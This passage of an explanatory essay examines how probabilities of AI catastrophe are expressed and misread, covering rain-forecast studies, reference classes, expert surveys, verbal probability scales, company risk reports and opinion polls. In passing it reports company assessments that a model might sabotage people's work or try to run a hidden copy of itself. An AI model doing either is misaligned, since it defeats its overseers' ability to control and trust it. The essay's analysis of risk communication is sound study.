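Several researchers have since asked whether the public is as confused as the 2005 survey suggests, and the answer depends a good deal on how they pose the question.

Susan Joslyn and her colleagues asked more than 450 college students in the Pacific Northwest how long it would rain and over how much of the region (University of Washington, *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts*, 2009). The correct answer to both questions was "can't tell from this forecast," which 43 percent of the students chose both times. In a later experiment, 52 percent knew that the forecast didn't cover time or area. Students made fewer errors when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain, since "30 percent chance of rain, 70 percent chance of no rain" is hard to read as a promise of rain.

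Naming the reference class, as Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed, has not worked reliably. *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2016) reports two studies with 1,337 people in Britain and the United States, most of whom misread the forecasts. Stating the reference class helped only when the forecast also made clear which area it covered.

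The two psychologists then wondered whether the test itself was partly at fault. Its correct answer, "It will rain on 30 percent of the days like tomorrow", is an odd sentence, since there is only one tomorrow. In *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) they asked 92 Americans to rate it alongside other readings, and 34 percent called it absolutely incomprehensible. Forecasters run many simulations of tomorrow's weather, with small changes to the starting conditions, and count how many produce rain. The psychologists therefore wrote a new correct option, that rain will fall "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts".

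Of the Americans who picked one of the ready-made options, 67 percent chose the new wording, compared with 53 percent of a similar group who chose "days like tomorrow" in an earlier study. But some may have chosen the new wording for the wrong reason. In a pilot test, 29 percent thought it referred to forecasters' opinions, and the main study had no option for that view. A plainer question avoids this problem. When asked what was uncertain, 73 percent of the 114 participants recognised that it might not rain at all, though they were younger and better educated than Americans in general.

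A survey in Germany found much less understanding. Interviewers gave a representative sample of 1,004 people a clearer version of the correct answer, that it will rain on 30 percent of the days for which this forecast is issued. Only 23 percent chose it, compared with 77 percent of 144 German weather service staff with relevant training and duties. So the share of people who understand that a 30 percent forecast leaves it uncertain whether it will rain ranges from about a quarter of Germans to about three-quarters of the young Americans. Even among the young Americans, a large minority misunderstood a forecast that many people see every day, and few people have had similar practice with estimates of AI risk.

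### Days like tomorrow, for AI

AI catastrophe has no past cases, so an estimate like Hubinger's has no natural reference class comparable to the "days like tomorrow" behind a rain forecast. Imagined futures can serve instead. A young woman in Athens told Gigerenzer's team that a 30 percent chance of rain meant, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." Likewise, a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe means that it happens in 10 of 100 imagined futures.

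The German wording provides something closer to a real class, which is all the events to which the same forecaster gives 10 percent. But this class is useful only for checking the forecaster's calibration. It doesn't tell listeners which event the forecaster had in mind, so the forecaster still has to state the area and period it covers.

For AI products already in use, there are plenty of cases, but it is hard to choose which ones to count. Murphy's students confused the chance of rain at one house with the chance of rain somewhere in the area. People could similarly confuse the chance that a chatbot causes harm in one conversation with the chance that it causes harm in at least one of many.

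Suppose a developer estimates that a conversation has a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to serious harm. Call this chance p. A single conversation passes without harm with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harm in n conversations is whatever remains:

> chance of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Conversations | Expected number of harms | Chance of at least one |
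|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 percent |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5 percent |
| 10 million | 1 | 63 percent |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995 percent |

The developer can say that the chance of harm is 1 in 10 million while a critic says that harm is almost certain, and both can be telling the truth. They agree about the product but use different reference classes. A parent deciding whether a child may use the chatbot needs a reference class between these two, such as one user over one year. For someone who has a thousand conversations a year, the chance of harm is about 1 in 10,000.

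The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, meaning that harm in one does not change the chance of harm in another. This is often false for software, because every user talks to a copy of the same model. For example, a model might have a 1 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that causes harm in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and otherwise never cause harm. Before anyone knows whether the flaw exists, the chance of harm in any one conversation is 0.01 × 0.00001, again 1 in 10 million. Over 100 million conversations, however, the chance of at least one harm is only about 1 percent. If the flaw does exist, about 1,000 of those conversations will cause harm.

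The expected number of harms is ten in both versions, because expected harms add up whether or not the harms are independent. That makes it safer to quote than the chance of at least one harm. But a regulator would prepare differently for ten scattered accidents than for a small chance of a thousand at once, so she needs to know what the conversations have in common.

This arithmetic doesn't give the probability of human extinction. Ten serious harms in 100 million conversations are terrible for the people involved, but they don't amount to the global catastrophe that Hubinger or Hinton had in mind, which would need separate causes.

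### The same gap in European law

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, which it defines as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. It doesn't specify which cases the probability covers. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, introduce this problem with the example of a 40 percent chance of rain and then apply it to AI. The probability of harm in a particular interaction is usually low, but the probability of harm in at least one interaction during the year is much higher because it accumulates over users and time.

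Social media is an example. One post may affect a reader's mental health very slightly, and harmful posts may be rare among all the posts people see. The risk looks small when measured per post, but it may be large when measured across a population over a year of posts.

The researchers' rain example needs the same correction as the chatbot calculation. They write that a 40 percent chance of rain at any given minute implies a nearly 100 percent chance of rain at some point in the day. That would follow if each minute's weather were independent, but rain comes in spells. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that it rains all day and a 60 percent chance that it stays dry. Then every minute has a 40 percent chance of rain, and so does the day as a whole. The researchers are right that the choice of event matters, but how much it matters depends on how closely the cases are linked.

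The choice matters in practice because companies often make it themselves. Under the Act, a company can exempt its system from the high-risk rules, even in a sensitive field such as the administration of justice, if it finds the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk in the European Commission's impact assessment or its guidelines. They fear "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever reading of probability puts its system in a lower category.

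A company could also report a low risk by collecting little data. If it has observed no harm and treats the observed frequency as the probability, it will calculate a risk of zero. That reasoning is weak. Suppose testers run 10,000 conversations and see no harm. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, they would still have had about a 5 percent chance of seeing none, since 0.9997^10,000 is roughly 0.05. They therefore can't confidently rule out a rate that would produce about 300 harms in a million conversations. To support a claim of 1 in 10 million with the same confidence, they would need about 30 million conversations without a harm.

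Gasiola and colleagues don't think one reading of probability suits every case, and they recommend that regulators ask for estimates under several. Each system would then come with a figure per interaction and a figure per year, which would make it harder to play down a risk by citing only the smaller one. Producing several estimates would also give companies more work, and the researchers acknowledge that testing and monitoring are especially expensive for small firms.

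### Chances, shares of experts and rates of behaviour

When Gigerenzer's team asked people to explain a 30% chance of rain in their own words, several in New York and Berlin said it meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. They had mistaken a probability for a share of experts, which is also easy to do with AI risk because so many of the published figures come from surveys of experts.

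| Statement | What the 10 percent is a percentage of |
|---|---|
| "I think there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036." | Nothing anyone can count. It measures how strongly the speaker believes in one event. |
| "Ten percent of AI researchers expect an AI catastrophe by 2036." | The researchers who answered |
| "The model gave dangerous advice in 10 percent of tests." | The test runs |

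If a hundred researchers each put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, their average estimate is 10 percent. The average is the same if ten are certain a catastrophe will happen and ninety are certain it won't. A minister who hears only the average can't tell whether her advisers agree that the risk is moderate or disagree sharply enough that someone should investigate why.

How often a model produces a given kind of output depends on the tests. If testers write prompts meant to provoke dangerous advice, the model will probably give such advice more often in the tests than in ordinary use. The 95 percent that Lohn mentions for tactical nuclear strikes is a rate of this kind, measured across simulated crises.

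### "Half of AI researchers"

A well-known claim, that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of human extinction, contains both a share and a probability. It spread in March 2023 through *The A.I. Dilemma*, a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology. That month they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari repeated it in a New York Times essay, which compared humanity to passengers boarding a plane when half of its engineers say it has a 10 percent chance of crashing.

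Someone who hears the claim in passing may misremember it as meaning that half of AI researchers expect extinction, or that the chance of extinction is 50 percent.

The claim comes from a question in a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group wrote to about 4,270 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2021, and 738 of them (17 percent) replied. It asked a random part of the sample what probability they put on "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 162 answers was 10 percent.

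"Half of AI researchers" therefore referred to about 81 people. The essay attributed the view to half of more than 700 people surveyed, most of whom had not answered this question. The question also covered more than extinction, since it could include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. The talk left this out, and the essay mentioned it in brackets. The question set no deadline, so the 10 percent covers the entire future.

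Another random group of 149 people answered a question about the same outcome from "future AI advances" of any kind, with no mention of losing control. Their median was 5 percent, lower than the median for the narrower question. It should have been at least as high, because any extinction that follows from a failure to control AI also follows from AI advances. No individual contradicted themselves, since different people answered each question. Chance could explain the gap between two such small groups, or the mention of losing control may have made the danger easier to picture.

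The survey also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day match humans at every task, and to divide 100 percent among possible long-run effects on humanity. Forty-eight percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, and a quarter gave it zero. These answers came closer to supporting the essay's claim about "half of those surveyed", but they depended on an assumption that the essay didn't mention.

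A larger survey followed in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or an outcome as bad. The median was again 10 percent for the question about failure to control AI, which 661 people answered, and 5 percent for the one about AI advances in general, which 1,321 answered. A third version, limited to the next 100 years, also had a median of 5 percent. With groups this large, the gap between the first two medians is unlikely to be chance and probably came from the wording. But people favor round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10.

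"Half" is thus at the top of the range, but the claim isn't badly wrong. Most of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted didn't reply, and those who did may worry more or less than the rest. AI has also advanced a lot since 2023, and many of them may have changed their minds in either direction. The Delphi survey of late 2025 can't settle this, because it covered a million deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2030. A short, accurate version would be that in a 2023 survey, 38 to 51 percent of the AI researchers who responded, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something as bad.

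## Words instead of numbers: "likely", "very low", "cannot be ruled out"

Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. His employer, Anthropic, uses words to rate the danger from its own models. In February 2026 it said there was a "very low but not negligible" risk that its best model would sabotage people's work, with catastrophic results later. Both judgements could be right, because Hubinger meant all AI over ten years and the company meant models it had already built. But anyone who wants to compare them has to turn "very low" into a number, and it could as easily mean 3 percent as 1 in 100,000. American intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951.

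### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate on whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia. They concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had approved the wording. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the Board had had in mind. Kent replied that his own figure was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

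Kent then asked the other Board members. Each had been thinking of different odds, from about 20 percent to 80 percent. They had worked over the text and agreed on a sentence without noticing that they disagreed about whether an invasion was probable. It was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and Kent wondered whether they had really agreed on any of the earlier ones.

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, decided to tie the words to numbers. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but saw that their evidence was too rough for such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them anyway. So they started again from five levels of odds and looked for words to fit. Kent also wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate. He wanted them to use it without adjectives like "serious", which imply odds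 that the writer hasn't committed to.

Kent reserved "possible" for statements that give no odds, and he accepted "could" as a synonym. Under his rule, Jacob Coxon declined to give any odds when he wrote that AI "could kill us all". Kent also recognized that "could" can describe a capability, as in "the Soviets could develop such and such a radar". Headlines about a 10 percent chance that AI "could" kill everyone mixed the two uses.

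Some colleagues wanted the chart inside the back cover of every estimate. Others laughed, and several important people never bothered to learn what it was for. Kent called his most determined opponents the "poets". One of them accused him of giving language "a bogus precision", and they defended phrases such as "may well" for the flavour they add. Kent answered that these phrases still conveyed odds, and that writers used them to suggest a likelihood they couldn't support. He conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer conveys it. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary and spent the next decade or so pestering his colleagues one at a time.

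### One word, several ranges

Intelligence agencies have since adopted numerical ranges for probability phrases, which Kent had tried and failed to introduce. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), and British analysts use a "probability yardstick". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale. The table gives the percentage range for each phrase.

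| Phrase | Kent | ICD 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain, virtually certain | 87–99 | 95–99 | 95–100 | 99–100 |
| very likely, highly likely | 87–99 | 80–95 | 80–90 | 90–100 |
| likely, probable | 63–87 | 55–80 | 55–75 | 66–100 |
| about even | 40–60 | 45–55 | no phrase | 33–66 |
| realistic possibility | not allowed | no phrase | 40–50 | no phrase |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–40 | 20–45 | 25–35 | 0–33 |
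| very unlikely, highly unlikely | no phrase | 5–20 | 10–20 | 0–10 |
| almost certainly not | 2–12 | no phrase | no phrase | no phrase |
| remote, exceptionally unlikely | no phrase | 1–5 | 0–5 | 0–1 |

An 85 percent chance is "very likely" under ICD 203, the US intelligence standard, but only "likely" on the IPCC's scale for climate science. "Unlikely" causes more confusion. The IPCC's range for it runs from zero to a third, so a climate scientist may use it for a 2 percent chance, while a reader trained on ICD 203 will assume at least 20 percent. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is "likely" as well.

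Scales also change over time. "Realistic possibility" covered 25 to 50 percent on the scale that Britain's Defence Intelligence used in 2015, but 40 to 50 percent on the later British yardstick. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compared the older British scale with the American one and found that they differed on every phrase.

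For AI catastrophe, these scales are least useful at the probabilities people disagree about most. ICD 203 has no phrase for a chance below 1 percent, which is where the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and many other sceptical estimates lie. An American analyst following ICD 203 who agreed with Geoffrey Hinton's lower figure of 10 percent would have to call the catastrophe "very unlikely".

### Do readers follow the scale?

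The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have repeatedly tested the IPCC's scale by showing people sentences from its reports, such as one stating that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent, and asking what probability the authors meant. One study used samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. Some participants had a link to the IPCC's table, while others saw the numbers in brackets after each phrase. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that people followed the link only one time in eight. Answers matched the official meaning 27 percent of the time among participants given the link and 40 percent among those shown the numbers in brackets.

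The scale itself may have been at fault. Ho and Budescu's team used the American participants' answers to work out which ranges fitted their understanding of the words. By one method, "very likely" started at 75 percent instead of 90, and "likely" ran from 40 to 75. When the team applied the new ranges to the British and Australian answers, between 41 and 50 percent fell inside them, compared with 25 to 27 percent for the IPCC's ranges. A scale built from readers' intuitions therefore matched more answers, but it still missed at least half because readers differ so much from one another.

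Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ICD 203 and 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from American intelligence reports and gave the lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind. Participants saw one of four formats:

- the phrase alone;
- the phrase with a link to the table;
- the phrase with a note that appeared when they moved the mouse over it;
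- the phrase with its range in brackets.

The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, ICD 203 defines "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 percent. Someone who thought it meant 1 to 15 percent scored 53 percent, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together.

| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
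|---|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Mouse-over note | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only about half of those with a link or a mouse-over note ever used it, which counts against the usual practice of defining the words once in a table at the front of a report. Somewhat surprisingly, even when people had the official numbers in front of them, their answers overlapped with those numbers by only two-thirds. Some may have answered with what they thought the authors really believed.

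Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested numbers without words, which neither of those experiments did. Their 1,202 Canadian and American participants saw a NATO scale on which "likely" means 60 to 90 percent and "unlikely" means 10 to 40 percent. They then read an analyst's forecast that it was likely, or unlikely, that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (in other versions, die). Some people read only the word, some only the range, and some both.

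Among people who read only the word, 40 percent gave a best estimate inside NATO's range, compared with 69 percent of those who saw the range, either alone or beside the word. The typical reader who saw only the word put both "likely" and "unlikely" at about 50 percent. Almost a quarter of this group answered exactly 50, and the researchers suspect that many meant "I don't know". The forecast's mention of "half" of the civilians may have suggested 50 to some people, but only 3 to 6 percent of those who saw the range answered 50, and their forecast mentioned "half" too.

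### What shifts the meaning of a word

Readers in these experiments also tended to pull extreme phrases towards the middle, taking "very unlikely" to mean something likelier than intended and "very likely" something less likely. In one of Budescu's studies, the average estimate was 44 percent for "unlikely" and 54 percent for "likely", though the IPCC defines them as below 33 percent and above 66 percent.

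Readers do not shift every phrase toward 50 percent. Wintle and colleagues found this shift for the most extreme phrases, but their participants read plain "likely" as about 74 percent, well above the middle of ICD 203's range. The IPCC's printed scale may explain part of the difference, because it gives only one end of each range, as in ">66%", and readers stay closer to the intended meaning when they see both ends. For AI, the shift matters most at the very bottom of the scale. If a company judges a catastrophe to have a 1 in 10,000 chance and calls it "almost impossible", a reader who takes that to mean 2 percent has an estimate 200 times the company's.

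People also tend to give the same phrase a higher number when it describes a severe outcome than when it describes a mild one. The psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner showed this with environmental hazards in 2011. One explanation is that underestimating a disaster is worse than overestimating it, so people err on the side of caution. Readers also consider how common they think an event is, which can lower their estimates, since most terrible events are rare. None of the experiments described here involved an AI catastrophe, and with no past cases to suggest a rate, it is hard to guess which influence would be stronger.

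The choice of phrase also steers readers towards or away from an outcome. "There is some possibility that the treatment will help" makes people think of reasons it might, while "It is quite uncertain that the treatment will help" makes them think of reasons it might not. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun gave people one phrase or the other, and almost three times as many endorsed the treatment after reading "some possibility". A separate group had assigned the two phrases the same numbers, so the difference came from the recommendation people read into each phrase.

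Kent had also warned in a footnote that if an analyst thinks something important has a 30 percent chance of happening and calls it "improbable", the sentence will sound much more negative than the analyst intends. Similarly, Hinton's 10 percent counts as "very unlikely" on the American scale, but "it is very unlikely that AI will wipe us out" sounds like reassurance, while "there is a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe us out" sounds like a warning.

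A number does not remove this effect entirely, because a writer must still choose whether to report a 10 percent chance of extinction or a 90 percent chance of survival. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, though, people's estimates showed no detectable difference between hearing about civilians surviving and hearing about civilians dying, even when the analyst gave the probability only in words.

### "Very low" in company reports

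Anthropic publishes the most detailed ratings of this kind. The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and the company has since rated the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) several times.

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | those in use that summer | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
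| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for" earlier models |
| August 2026 | all, including an unreleased "Model 2" | "low" |

The reader can see that the rating rose twice in 2026 but can't tell by how much. Between February and April the risk may have doubled or grown a hundredfold, since "very low" could cover either increase. Even the distinction between "low" and "very low" isn't applied consistently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, rates four dangers in one table. Three are "very low", with or without "but not negligible", and one, the development of new chemical or biological weapons, is "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary below the table calls all four "low". Someone who remembered only that summary would have seen no change in August.

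The scales in the earlier table cannot translate these ratings, because they measure likelihood and the company is rating risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) writes that Anthropic's August report treats the risk as the expected harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. A "very low" risk could then be a tiny chance of an enormous harm or a larger chance of a smaller one.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026). However, it found several supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Members of Kent's Board also agreed on a phrase in 1951, though they had probabilities as far apart as 20 and 80 percent in mind. Without a number from each organisation,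 nobody can tell how closely Anthropic and METR agree.

"Very low but not negligible" also gives readers reason both to relax and to keep paying attention, and a journalist short of space is likely to keep only half of it. The Indian broadcaster NDTV quoted the February phrase in full, but the defence news site SOFX kept only the reassuring half. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) gives the company's assessment of "overall catastrophic risk" as very low. This also widened the claim, because in the sabotage report that SOFX was covering, Anthropic had rated only the harm a model might cause by its own actions, not cases in which people deliberately use it for harm. Readers of the headline would naturally have taken "very low" as a rating of the danger from chemical weapons.

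In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) accurately reported that the company had raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The headline omits Anthropic's explanation, quoted by thezvi, that its arguments supported a rating of "very low" but it chose "low" out of caution "due to increased uncertainty". The new rating therefore reflected how sure the company was as well as how much harm it expected.

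The new rating still drew attention away from plainer facts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* said most coverage led with the rating, but described another disclosure as more serious. For about eleven months, the filters meant to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon had not been running on chats with contractors. The figure of 133 million chats is definite, but it does not measure the chance that any of them did harm.

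### "Cannot be ruled out"

Taken literally, "cannot be ruled out" fits any probability above zero. In February, Anthropic wrote that it could not "confidently rule out" rare situations in which Claude Opus 4.6 would try something like running a hidden copy of itself. The company added that such a situation was "fairly unlikely" to coincide with a good opportunity. Readers who see only the first statement may conclude that the company expects such attempts. Others will dismiss the warning, since hardly anything can be ruled out.

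Companies mostly use "cannot be ruled out" to say who has to prove what. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. "Critical" is OpenAI's name for its highest level of dangerous capability, though a newspaper reader will probably take it as an ordinary adjective. The report described what the model might be able to do and gave no estimate of how likely an attack was. Similarly, OpenAI wrote in the August 2025 system card for GPT-5 (the safety document released with the model) that it had no "definitive evidence" the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was applying its stricter safeguards as a precaution.

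Google DeepMind reported in its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model had reached an early-warning level for knowledge useful in making weapons of mass destruction. The company sets that level below the one it considers dangerous, so that it has time to react. A reader could easily mistake the warning for a finding that the model was already dangerous.

In all these cases the company has decided to take precautions unless it can show that a model is safe, which is a sensible rule for severe harms. But when the company says "we cannot rule it out", the public learns only that it lacks proof of safety. The company might privately put the chance that the model has the dangerous ability at 2 percent or at 60 percent, and would take the same precautions either way.

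### When a language model handles the words

Many people now read a chatbot's summary of a long report instead of the report itself, so the way chatbots interpret words like "possible" can affect what people learn. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven probability phrases and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did and gave similar numbers for most of them, but their numbers were somewhat higher for nearly every phrase. For "possible", the models' average was about 51, compared with 37 for people.

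The researchers point out that someone who reads a model's statement that "side effects are unlikely" will tend to imagine a smaller risk than the model would attach to the word. When a model turns a person's "unlikely" into a number, the error should run the other way, and its summary would overstate the risk.

They also tested each model's consistency by asking it to turn a number into a phrase and later to turn the phrase back into a number. GPT-5.5 was within 4.5 points of the original on average. Four smaller models missed by 26 to 28 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

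In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated probability estimates and asked them to describe the result with phrases much like the IPCC's. GPT-5.4 chose almost perfectly and always gave the same answer to the same input. Its choices were about 8 points from the ranges that experts use, while most of the other models, many of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points. All nine tended to overstate the likelihood. They did much worse at describing how uncertain the estimates were. Even GPT-5.4 mostly used "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", however widely the estimates were spread.

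A model's own expressions of confidence can be even stranger. When GPT-4o answered science questions in *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), the average probability that went with "I think" was 71 percent, while "very likely" averaged 35.5 percent. Phrases that the model rarely uses could produce odd averages by chance. Newer models have since overtaken those tested in all three studies, and the gap between large and small models suggests that the newer ones will do better at matching words to likelihoods.

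None of the three teams tested summaries of risk reports, but at least one summary shows what can go wrong. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor with summaries that it labels as machine-written and does not treat as its official view. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) states that Anthropic will not release Model 2 "due to increased concerns over AI misalignment and cybersecurity risks". The company had told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release. Thezvi thought that danger might be one reason among several, but the summary presented that possibility as fact.

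### The case for words

Forecasters usually prefer to express probability in words, while their readers usually prefer numbers, as Mandel and Irwin note from earlier studies. In one set of tweets from the American National Weather Service, 99.9 percent of the forecasts that expressed a chance used words. One reason is that words take less effort, and another is that nobody can show that "likely" was wrong. Some forecasters also believe that numbers confuse the people they advise, a belief examined in a later section.

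A better reason to use words is that a number can look like a measurement. If Anthropic wrote that the risk of sabotage was 0.3 percent, readers would reasonably assume that someone had calculated it. Nobody could have, and "very low" sounds as rough as the judgement behind it. People also naturally talk about chance in words, and numbers may not help some readers. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, about one in ten of the people who saw only words answered 50 percent with no range, which suggested to the researchers that they couldn't connect the word with a number at all.

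The worry about false precision applies mostly to single figures. "Between 0.01 and 2 percent" is very vague, but unlike "very low", it makes clear that the company doesn't mean 10 percent. A company that can't choose even such a range could follow Kent and say that the event is possible but that it can't estimate the odds. Yann LeCun's "wild guess" comes close to this.

Keeping the word beside the range neither helped nor hurt in Mandel and Irwin's experiment, but it may sometimes do harm. They cite a study of a cancer treatment's side effects, in which people overestimated the risk far more when they read "common" with "up to 1 in 10" than when they read only the number.

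Wintle and colleagues describe how Alan Barnes had analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit put a figure after each probability phrase from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first because they feared readers would think the figures had been calculated scientifically. Barnes reported that people got used to the numbers, which made everyone pay closer attention to the judgements.

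## What opinion polls on AI extinction measure

Within a week of the September 2026 warnings, polling firms were asking Americans about human extinction. The experts had given probabilities, but the polls measured the share of people who chose each of a few options, such as "moderate risk" or "somewhat concerned". Pollsters usually add several of these shares together for the headline figure.

Poll results depend heavily on which answer option people think fits their belief. Suppose a hundred respondents all put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 10 percent. The share reported as seeing at least a moderate risk would be 100 percent if they all called that chance a "moderate risk", and zero if they all called it a "small risk".

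### From five options to 63 percent

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The figures for the three highest options come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and the rest come from the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026).

| Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | Share |
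|---|---|
| almost certain | 17% |
| significant | 20% |
| moderate | 26% |
| small | 15% |
| none | 7% |
| no answer | 15% |

The first three rows add up to 63 percent. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) correctly reported this as the share who see at least a "moderate risk". Other outlets reported the answers as fear, although someone can think a risk is moderate without being afraid of it. Common Dreams ran the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore (2026) went further with *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

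The figure in the Common Dreams headline is also too low in one respect, because the 15 percent who chose "small" believe that AI could end humanity as well. Including them brings the share to 78 percent, the total that Sputnik gave. An editor could have used the same table to report that 37 percent see a significant risk or worse, or that 48 percent see a moderate risk at most.

The margin of error, 2.2 points either way, covers only chance differences in who was sampled. It doesn't cover the choice of answer options or the cutoff the editor picks, which here moves the headline figure between 17 and 78 percent.

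The options also mix likelihood with severity. "Almost certain" describes likelihood, but a "significant risk" can be a small chance of something terrible. Evan Hubinger, whose estimate is more than 10 percent, and someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not might both have chosen "significant".

The 17 percent are harder to interpret. If they meant their answers literally, they are far more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher, who estimated 5 or 10 percent in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Few people who think extinction likely seem to treat it as an urgent political issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from about three months earlier, in which 27 percent said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter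 thought extinction likely but didn't name AI.

Jain's title weakens "likely" to "could" and presents a ranking of issues as indifference. People may care a lot about extinction and still put the cost of living first, because it affects them this month or because they think politicians can do something about it. Some may also never have considered the question before the pollster asked, so their "likely" was a passing impression.

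### What "concerned" measures

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", a higher headline figure than the 63 percent from Public First's poll. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million can agree that AI could potentially threaten human survival, and may well find that somewhat concerning. AI could also threaten human survival without causing extinction.

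Respondents may not have been thinking of rogue machines either. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. International Business Times changed "concerned" to "fear" in its headline, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), although a Quinnipiac professor had spoken of "the fear of harm" when he presented the results.

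According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The question excludes deliberate misuse, which Quinnipiac's respondents worried about most, but includes harm to a single person. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans think it very likely that such AI will significantly harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who trusts that the safeguards will be in place can agree and still expect no harm.

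The word "concerned" has made polls on AI extinction hard to interpret since the first ones were run. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that ran its own poll that month, pointed out that respondents might be reporting how probable they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or some mixture of these.

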